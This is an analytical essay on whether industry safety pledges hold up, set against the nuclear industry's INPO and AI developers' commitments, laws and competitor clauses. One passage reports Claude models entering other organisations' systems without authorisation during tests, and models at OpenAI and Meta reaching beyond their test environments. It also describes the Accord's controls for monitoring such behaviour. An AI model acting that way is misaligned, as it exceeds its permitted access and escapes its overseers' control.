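When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues but accepted that top management was responsible. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), he resigned five days later, after INPO's criticism had become public. The NRC (1988) fined Philadelphia Electric later that year and said the fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

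INPO's influence is hard to separate from the regulator's. The NRC's commissioners had already rejected the company's claim that its problems were confined to the plant, and Peach Bottom could not restart without the NRC's approval. But Pate's letter made it much harder for the directors to keep blaming the operators.

### What did INPO have that Responsible Care lacked?

INPO's own staff inspected plants and compared each visit with earlier ones. By September 1987, Pate could give the chief executive a table of problems that had recurred since 1984. Before certification, by contrast, chemical companies assessed themselves, so a careless company could report that it was making progress.

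INPO could also take a bad report directly to the company's directors, who could replace the managers it criticised. The fellow utility executives advising INPO understood the business well enough to judge those managers' excuses. The chemical association relied mainly on embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives, who had no power to dismiss them.

Insurance gave INPO's findings financial consequences. Since 1984, Philadelphia Electric's insurer had made cover conditional on receiving INPO's evaluations, so it could distinguish a badly run plant from a good one. After Bhopal, by contrast, some insurers were reluctant to cover any firm that handled chemicals, even if its operations posed no danger to the public. A chemical company had little to gain from such an insurer by being more careful than its rivals.

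Finally, the NRC could shut a plant down. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Chemical companies had regulators too, but Responsible Care did not send them bad assessments to act on. King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the shutdown came first, and INPO then used the pressure the shutdown created.

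Two programmes are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, though the results of certification suggest that inspection alone was not enough. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so Philadelphia Electric's peers had little reason to fear losing customers by helping it, or to attack it for commercial gain.

### Would joint punishment be legal, and fair to newcomers?

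Firms that punish a competitor together can look much like a cartel. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dressmakers that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of its members' designs. The Court held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying was illegal. Compliant firms therefore can't assume that they may jointly boycott a defector because it broke the rules.

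King and Lenox write that antitrust rules, which often restrict the explicit penalties an association can impose, partly explain Responsible Care's gentle approach. There are probably other reasons, since the association never even used its power to expel members.

One proposal is to let "informed outsiders" impose the penalties. These could be a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners who publish each firm's record. Outsiders are less likely than rival firms to use a safety rule to hurt a competitor. The film industry's trade association, for example, leaves film ratings to an independent board.

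INPO's approach at Peach Bottom was similar. Pate asked for the facts to go to an insurer, the plant's co-owners and a regulator, each of which could make its own decision. He did not ask other utilities to stop dealing with Philadelphia Electric. Passing on the facts probably carries less legal risk than a boycott, but it depends on outsiders being able and willing to act.

Barnett and King point out that membership can show a firm is safe only if joining costs too much for firms with poor standards. But a start-up with good standards may also struggle to pay, especially if established firms write the rules and demand procedures that only a large company needs. Responsible Care avoided much of this problem by letting members set their own targets, but then the dirtier firms joined.

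An industry can judge firms by their accidents and emissions instead of their paperwork, and admit any firm that meets the standard. That should make it harder for incumbents to invent expensive procedures, although a new firm may have little record to judge. Larger firms can also help smaller ones comply, as Responsible Care's members reportedly did. INPO's experience is not much of a guide for the treatment of new firms, because American regulators approved no new nuclear plants between the Three Mile Island accident and 2008, when Barnett and King wrote.

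## What happened when AI developers fell short of shared safety pledges?

AI developers made their best-known joint safety promises to governments rather than to a trade association, and until 2026 no government could fine a company for breaking one. Several companies publicly fell short of their promises and faced little more than bad press. If unpunished breaches spread easily, other companies should have started breaking their promises too.

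### Three pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than the best then available. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers call such a report a *system card* or *model card*.

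Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not joined the 2023 commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to be open about their risk assessments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

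Neither pledge had an enforcer. A government could criticise a company that broke its word, or try to pass a law.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that offers such models in Europe. A company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

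### Did one missing report lead to the next?

Five releases in the first seven months of 2025 drew complaints about their safety documentation:

| Product | Release in 2025 | Safety documentation at release | What the company published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | None | A system card, some weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | None | A six-page model card, about three weeks later |
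| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | A model card that critics found too thin | |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | No system card, but a website with safety results for its models |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | None | A model card, about six weeks later |

The order of the omissions makes them look like a habit spreading from firm to firm. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 when Google's card was almost three weeks overdue, so it could see that a competitor was getting away with the omission. When Google's card finally appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the card part of "a race to the bottom".

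Other details make it less likely that OpenAI was copying Google. OpenAI had already been late with the safety report for Deep Research, which it released seven weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its stated reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 report also had nothing to do with Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025), and OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful than the best available, so OpenAI could at least argue that GPT-4.1 was exempt. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report, which it probably would not have done if it had concluded from Google's example that these reports no longer mattered.

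Under its reading of the pledge, OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without a report, even though it advertised the model as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-4o's evaluation had found some risks, though not enough to block its release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were serious enough to block release. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained in Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse. Any competitor with a model slightly less capable than its own best could make the same argument without admitting a breach.

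Google also denied breaking its promise. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Bankston thought Google had either not finished its safety tests before the release or decided to withhold the results until every user had access. Not finishing the tests would be much worse, because they are supposed to inform the decision to release.

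xAI is the easiest case. It had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It therefore had no higher standard to abandon, and Grok 4 can't be an example of matching.

All these companies also faced the same pressures. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who spoke to Nolan and Kahn, thought the pressure to be first had grown and was lowering standards across the industry. The Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come first. A company that had made its promises mainly to please the Biden White House had less reason to keep them in 2025, whatever its rivals did.

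Rivals could have learned little about enforcement from Google's delay. In the earlier one-year calculation, an unpunished breach matters because it lowers a firm's estimate of the chance of a fine, but here every signatory already knew that the chance was zero. They could still learn how the public would react, and OpenAI may have noticed that Google survived two weeks of criticism. Unlike in the Barclays case, however, no email or recorded call shows this, so the events of spring 2025 are only weak evidence of matching.

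### What did rivals say about Grok 4?

Researchers at two competitors criticised xAI by name. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the best practices of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he said that developers usually publish a system card and gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples.

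Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks questioned which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have warranted extra safeguards.

This is the kind of peer pressure that the permit holders in California don't seem to have put on Uber. But it came from individual employees, and their companies gave up nothing. Barak's criticism was also slightly awkward for OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier.

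xAI published its first model card and a risk management framework in August. The criticism may have helped, but xAI had also promised in Seoul to publish such a framework, and on 31 July it agreed to sign the EU code's chapter on safety, which requires one. Publication did not satisfy the critics in any case. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

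OpenAI also responded to criticism. A month after releasing GPT-4.1, it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

Most of the next flagship models came out with reports, which suggests that the omissions hadn't changed what developers expected of each other. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 on the day of its release, 7 August 2025, and Google published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro that November. The companies seem to have still treated a report as normal for their best models, while disputing how soon it was due and which models needed one.

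### Meta refuses to sign, and the others sign anyway

The EU code is a cleaner test, because one large company refused to sign while several competitors were still deciding. OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer, announced soon after the code's publication that they would sign. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

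Three days after Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Anthropic said it intended to sign. Google followed on 30 July, although it complained that the AI Act and the code might slow down AI in Europe. When the Commission published its first list of signatories at the start of August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were all on it. No company that had promised to sign seems to have backed out because of Meta's refusal.

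xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the code's copyright rules an overreach. This could be a milder version of Meta's refusal, made easier because Meta had gone first. But xAI had objections of its own, and it accepted the part of the code that deals with catastrophic risk, three weeks after releasing Grok 4 with no safety report at all. On safety, its partial signature was a step up.

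The others had little reason to follow Meta. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the code's procedures but not the Act, so it gained much less of an advantage than a company that stays out of an ordinary pledge. The Commission had also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. In the public-goods examples a firm always earns more by staying out, but with a binding law behind the code, signing may have served a company better than refusing. We can therefore infer little from the companies' behaviour about what they would do for a pledge with no law behind it.

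### Two states turn the promises into law

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain had passed a law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, which includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The first two duties are close to what the companies had promised at the White House and in Seoul. California's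 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law would have made the excuses of 2025 harder to use. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 just because o3 was better. Google's "preview" label might have helped a little more, since under the law, giving access to a model mainly for development or evaluation isn't deployment. But Google was also offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to American college students, and it would be hard to argue that this access was mainly for those purposes.

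New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York cannot enforce the law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California does not seem to have publicly penalised anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The accusation would have had no legal force a year earlier, when companies' frameworks were only voluntary promises.

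The fines are small for companies of this size. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of that. In the race models, a fine this small makes no difference to a firm that expects to win most of the market. If SB 53 changes behaviour, it will probably be because firms want to avoid an embarrassing lawsuit, or because the law protects employees who report dangers.

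The dates rule out the most obvious defections as the cause of these laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, announced the amendments that added its reporting duties on 9 July 2025, the same day xAI released Grok 4. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in early March, before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Wiener had also got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

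Patchy compliance seems to have helped the case for SB 53. California's legislature cited it as a reason in the law's findings, noting that the major developers had made safety frameworks standard practice but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Bankston had argued in April 2025 that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write rules the companies couldn't evade. The omissions made reinforcement of the rules somewhat more likely, but legislators were responding to lapses by several companies and to a campaign that was already under way.

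Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without it, developers might feel pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that already publishes its framework loses little from a law that makes its rivals do the same. Waymo made a similar calculation when it asked California to impose reporting duties on Tesla.

Congress could still undo both laws. The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA, a database of AI policies, collected the text in July 2026.

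### Did standards rise or fall?

Several groups have tried to score the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the 2023 pledge. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Partial compliance was therefore normal two years after the first companies signed, and a company that missed one promise was acting much like the others.

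The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has published its index repeatedly, so it can show change over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives grades for July 2026 alongside those from the previous winter:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
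| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies with two grades, four had their grades fall, three stayed level and one rose. OpenAI's fall means little, because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The grades of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further.

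The gap between the best and worst companies has widened, whereas it should be closing if the better companies were sinking to the level of the worst. Anthropic's C+ and xAI's D were less than 1.7 points apart in December, judging by the grade boundaries, and the difference had grown to 2.01 points by July. The order at the top has also been stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the top three in December and in the edition before that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

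Signing a pledge predicts these grades poorly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after refusing to sign the EU code, while Mistral, which had signed all of it, came last. xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh.

The overall grades do not show one important change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. The leaders therefore did converge downwards on a central part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop when the risk becomes intolerable. Some had added competitor clauses to their policies, which make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do.

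The companies may have kept their promises to publish model cards but weakened their promises to pause because pausing could hurt them more. Publishing a model card takes staff time and may be embarrassing, but the company can still release the model. A pause could let a competitor take the whole market. In laboratory experiments, people were also more likely to cooperate conditionally when they had less to gain from defecting.

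The index has its own biases. Seven outside reviewers, several of them prominent critics of how the industry handles risk, graded 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their low grades may reflect missing answers rather than bad practice. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. The reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous, so a company's score could fall even if its practices had not worsened.

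Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which mainly measures what developers disclose, found a sharper decline, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for both xAI and the image company Midjourney, so developers were again far from converging on a low standard.

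SB 53 took effect between the institute's two gradings and applied to most of the American companies in the table, but their grades did not rise together. However, the law is about publishing frameworks and reports, so it could improve only a few of the 37 indicators, and six months is a short time for grades to change.

### The White House Accord

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading developers were asking for more than voluntary promises. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international body led by the United States. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release.

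What they got on 29 September 2026 was another pledge. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

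- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems or accesses them in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

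The Accord contains no penalty, and at first it had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories left open turning it into law later, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. Amodei described the Accord as only "a start".

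Mascellino links the Accord's language on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories, so the Accord was not a response to one company's defection. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mark Zuckerberg said afterwards that the Accord was meant to assure the public that the technology was trustworthy, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The chemical companies had similar reasons for adopting Responsible Care after Bhopal, when the public distrusted all of them.

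*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had also written the first draft of the Accord. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. So Meta, the one large American developer that had refused the EU code, took the lead in creating its American successor. Unlike the EU code, the Accord has no regulator behind it. Meta's record suggests that a company can refuse a particular pledge because of its terms and still want the industry to have one.

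Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the text, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. This was surprising because both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. The text came together quickly, which may be why they did not sign. Zuckerberg had raised the idea at a state dinner only the week before.

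None of the six signatories appears to have withdrawn because of the two absences. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter and asked a council of scientific advisers to report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The last step is worded more softly, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day.

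The White House did not list Microsoft or Amazon among the companies at that meeting. Both companies may be taking many of the steps in the Accord anyway, but they have not accepted its dates.

The signatories have now accepted dates, which they had not done in September. This is a small sign of reinforcement, though it has required very little of them so far. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is still voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the pledge also fails to define who is qualified to do the work or what makes an auditor independent. An auditor might even review controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection seems right.

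The board committee is the most promising part of the Accord. At Peach Bottom, INPO got results by taking its findings past the managers to the directors, and under the Accord an auditor's findings would routinely go to directors. But INPO's findings also reached an insurer and a regulator that could shut the plant. AI companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot. Competitors will probably be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but they may never learn if the auditor finds serious problems and the company ignores them.

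## Why do AI developers make their safety rules depend on rivals?

The competitor clauses in some developers' safety policies are useful evidence because in them a company states in advance how it would respond to a rival that broke safety rules. Barclays' managers, by contrast, privately told staff to stay close to the other banks.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It distinguishes two levels of danger. A model that could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon is "High", and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon is "Critical", and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

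The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger on four conditions, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
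- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and the rival's stop only 20. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that stopping only 60 would add very little danger, and it would still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could then make the same argument more easily, since two models would have weak filters instead of one. The clause keeps each company's safeguards above the worst rival's, so how low they can fall depends on that rival. OpenAI also didn't promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later improved.

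Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. One factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release, and OpenAI would not have to announce that they had.

xAI's release of Grok 4 came three months after OpenAI published the clause, and it shows how hard the trigger would be to confirm. OpenAI would have needed to establish that Grok 4 had reached High capability and that its safeguards were inadequate. xAI had published no safety report, so outsiders had little evidence of either. A secretive defector is therefore less likely to set off the clause than one that openly admits to having weak safeguards.

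Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework was vaguer. Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it listed no conditions. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the danger thresholds only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally capable model could make Meta's seem acceptable.

OpenAI avoided this problem when it defined its thresholds. It measures how much more a model helps a novice build a weapon than the tools available in 2021 did, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make OpenAI's model look harmless. Anthropic similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons. Both companies therefore measure a model's danger without reference to their rivals, but let rivals affect how they respond to it.

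### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what its competitors did.

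In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that promise with two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

The lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable governments, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is mostly a list of activities, such as ambitious research on security, complete records of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

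An appendix to the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, there are three:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
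| Its closest rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

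A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet the second condition. In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon does not by itself trigger either promise to delay.

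Under the appendix, if Anthropic is four months ahead, it may have to spend most of that time on safety. If all its close rivals are careful, it has to be at least as careful. But neither commitment applies if even one close rival is careless, and the appendix contains no other commitment to delay in that case.

If Anthropic went ahead mainly because its own models added little to a danger that others had already created, it would still need its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report. It would also have to publish its reasoning, a comparison of its precautions with its competitors', and an account of its efforts to get governments to act. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and under the current policy it would "strongly consider" doing so.

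### Why change the rule before anyone breaks it?

Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

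Anthropic changed its policy expecting that a competitor would lower its standards, but it named none that had already done so. It was therefore not matching a rival in the ordinary sense. None of the earlier cases is quite like this. Barclays, for instance, waited until it could see its rivals' low figures before responding.

Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Washington had become less interested in regulation. Some protections the old policy would have required might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security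 community.

This last reason might well have forced a change even if every competitor had followed its safety rules, because a company that promises to pause until it achieves something impossible has promised to stop permanently. But this reason does not explain why Anthropic's remaining promises to delay should depend on rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think the policy was more binding. On this view, the old promise already depended on what competitors did, and the new policy only made that explicit.

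The timing still makes a practical difference. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to announce a weaker rule when it wanted to escape the stricter one, probably with a dangerous model ready to train, and critics would have known exactly what to object to. Instead, it faced most of that criticism early, while the downsides of pausing were still hypothetical.

A competitor clause may also have some legal value. A company that loosens its safeguards under such a clause could argue that it is still following its framework, as California's SB 53 requires. This probably mattered less to Anthropic than it might to other companies, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document.

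### Would the world be safer if the careful company stopped?

The case for Anthropic's clause depends on how Anthropic's presence affects other companies. Suppose two careless developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a careful one has a 2 percent chance, and the risks are independent. If the careful developer stops, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. If it continues without affecting the others, the chance is 20.6 percent, so stopping is safer.

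If the careful company's research and example reduce each rival's risk from 10 to 9 percent, the total falls to 18.8 percent, and carrying on is slightly safer than stopping. If its presence instead makes the rivals hurry and raises each one's risk to 11 percent, the total is 22.4 percent. With these numbers, a change of one percentage point in each rival's risk affects the total more than anything the careful company does to its own models.

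Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the company's influence is good. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safe practice is possible and others adopt it. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. The timing makes some influence likely, but all three companies faced the same public concern about AI and might have written similar frameworks anyway.

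Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also encouraging the race it fears. He says that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to compete too, and that the safety standard it is pulling them towards is still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, without pushing the frontier forward.

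Amodei concedes the last point in a footnote, but thinks a leader does more to raise the others' standards. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and calls this a real tension. Neither writer estimates how large the two effects are. Mowshowitz seems right that a company can have influence without leading, which weakens the argument that it must keep up with careless rivals to do any good. But a company that stopped developing AI entirely would have much less to show its rivals.

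Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, not that it had written a competitor clause.

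### Threat, excuse or assurance?

A competitor clause could discourage defection if rivals saw it as a threat, as in the race model where signatories play unsafe against a firm that refuses to sign. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's policy would do much to deter a rival that wanted to defect. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat because, although a defector would lose part of its advantage if OpenAI responded, OpenAI only reserved the right to respond and promised to remain the more careful of the two. Anthropic's policy contains no threat to become less safe.

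The clauses are more likely to serve as excuses, because a company that wants to loosen its safeguards for commercial reasons can nearly always find a less careful competitor. OpenAI would at least have to announce that it was using the clause, and Anthropic would need its board and trust to agree. These requirements make an excuse more embarrassing, but both companies could still make one because they judge for themselves whether the facts justify using the clause.

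Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is closer to an assurance that it will not take advantage of them if they all adopt strong precautions. This is how a conditional cooperator behaves, and it should appeal to a company that would gladly be careful but fears being the only one.

Two companies that give identical assurances can both stay safe or both stay unsafe. If both are already careful, they have to remain so, but if neither is, each can wait for strong evidence about the other without breaking its word. One of them has to become careful first, and under its policy Anthropic has promised to do so only when it has a clear lead.

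The word "every" also makes the assurance fragile. Suppose three close rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence of this for each. It will have the evidence for all three only 34 percent of the time. With five rivals, the figure is 17 percent. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and that it will have to use its best judgement.

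The people who make or check safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic have no right to inspect a competitor. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic hires outsiders about once a year to check that it has followed its procedures, but they do not assess whether its decisions were right. An outside reviewer must publish a judgement on the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report when the model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

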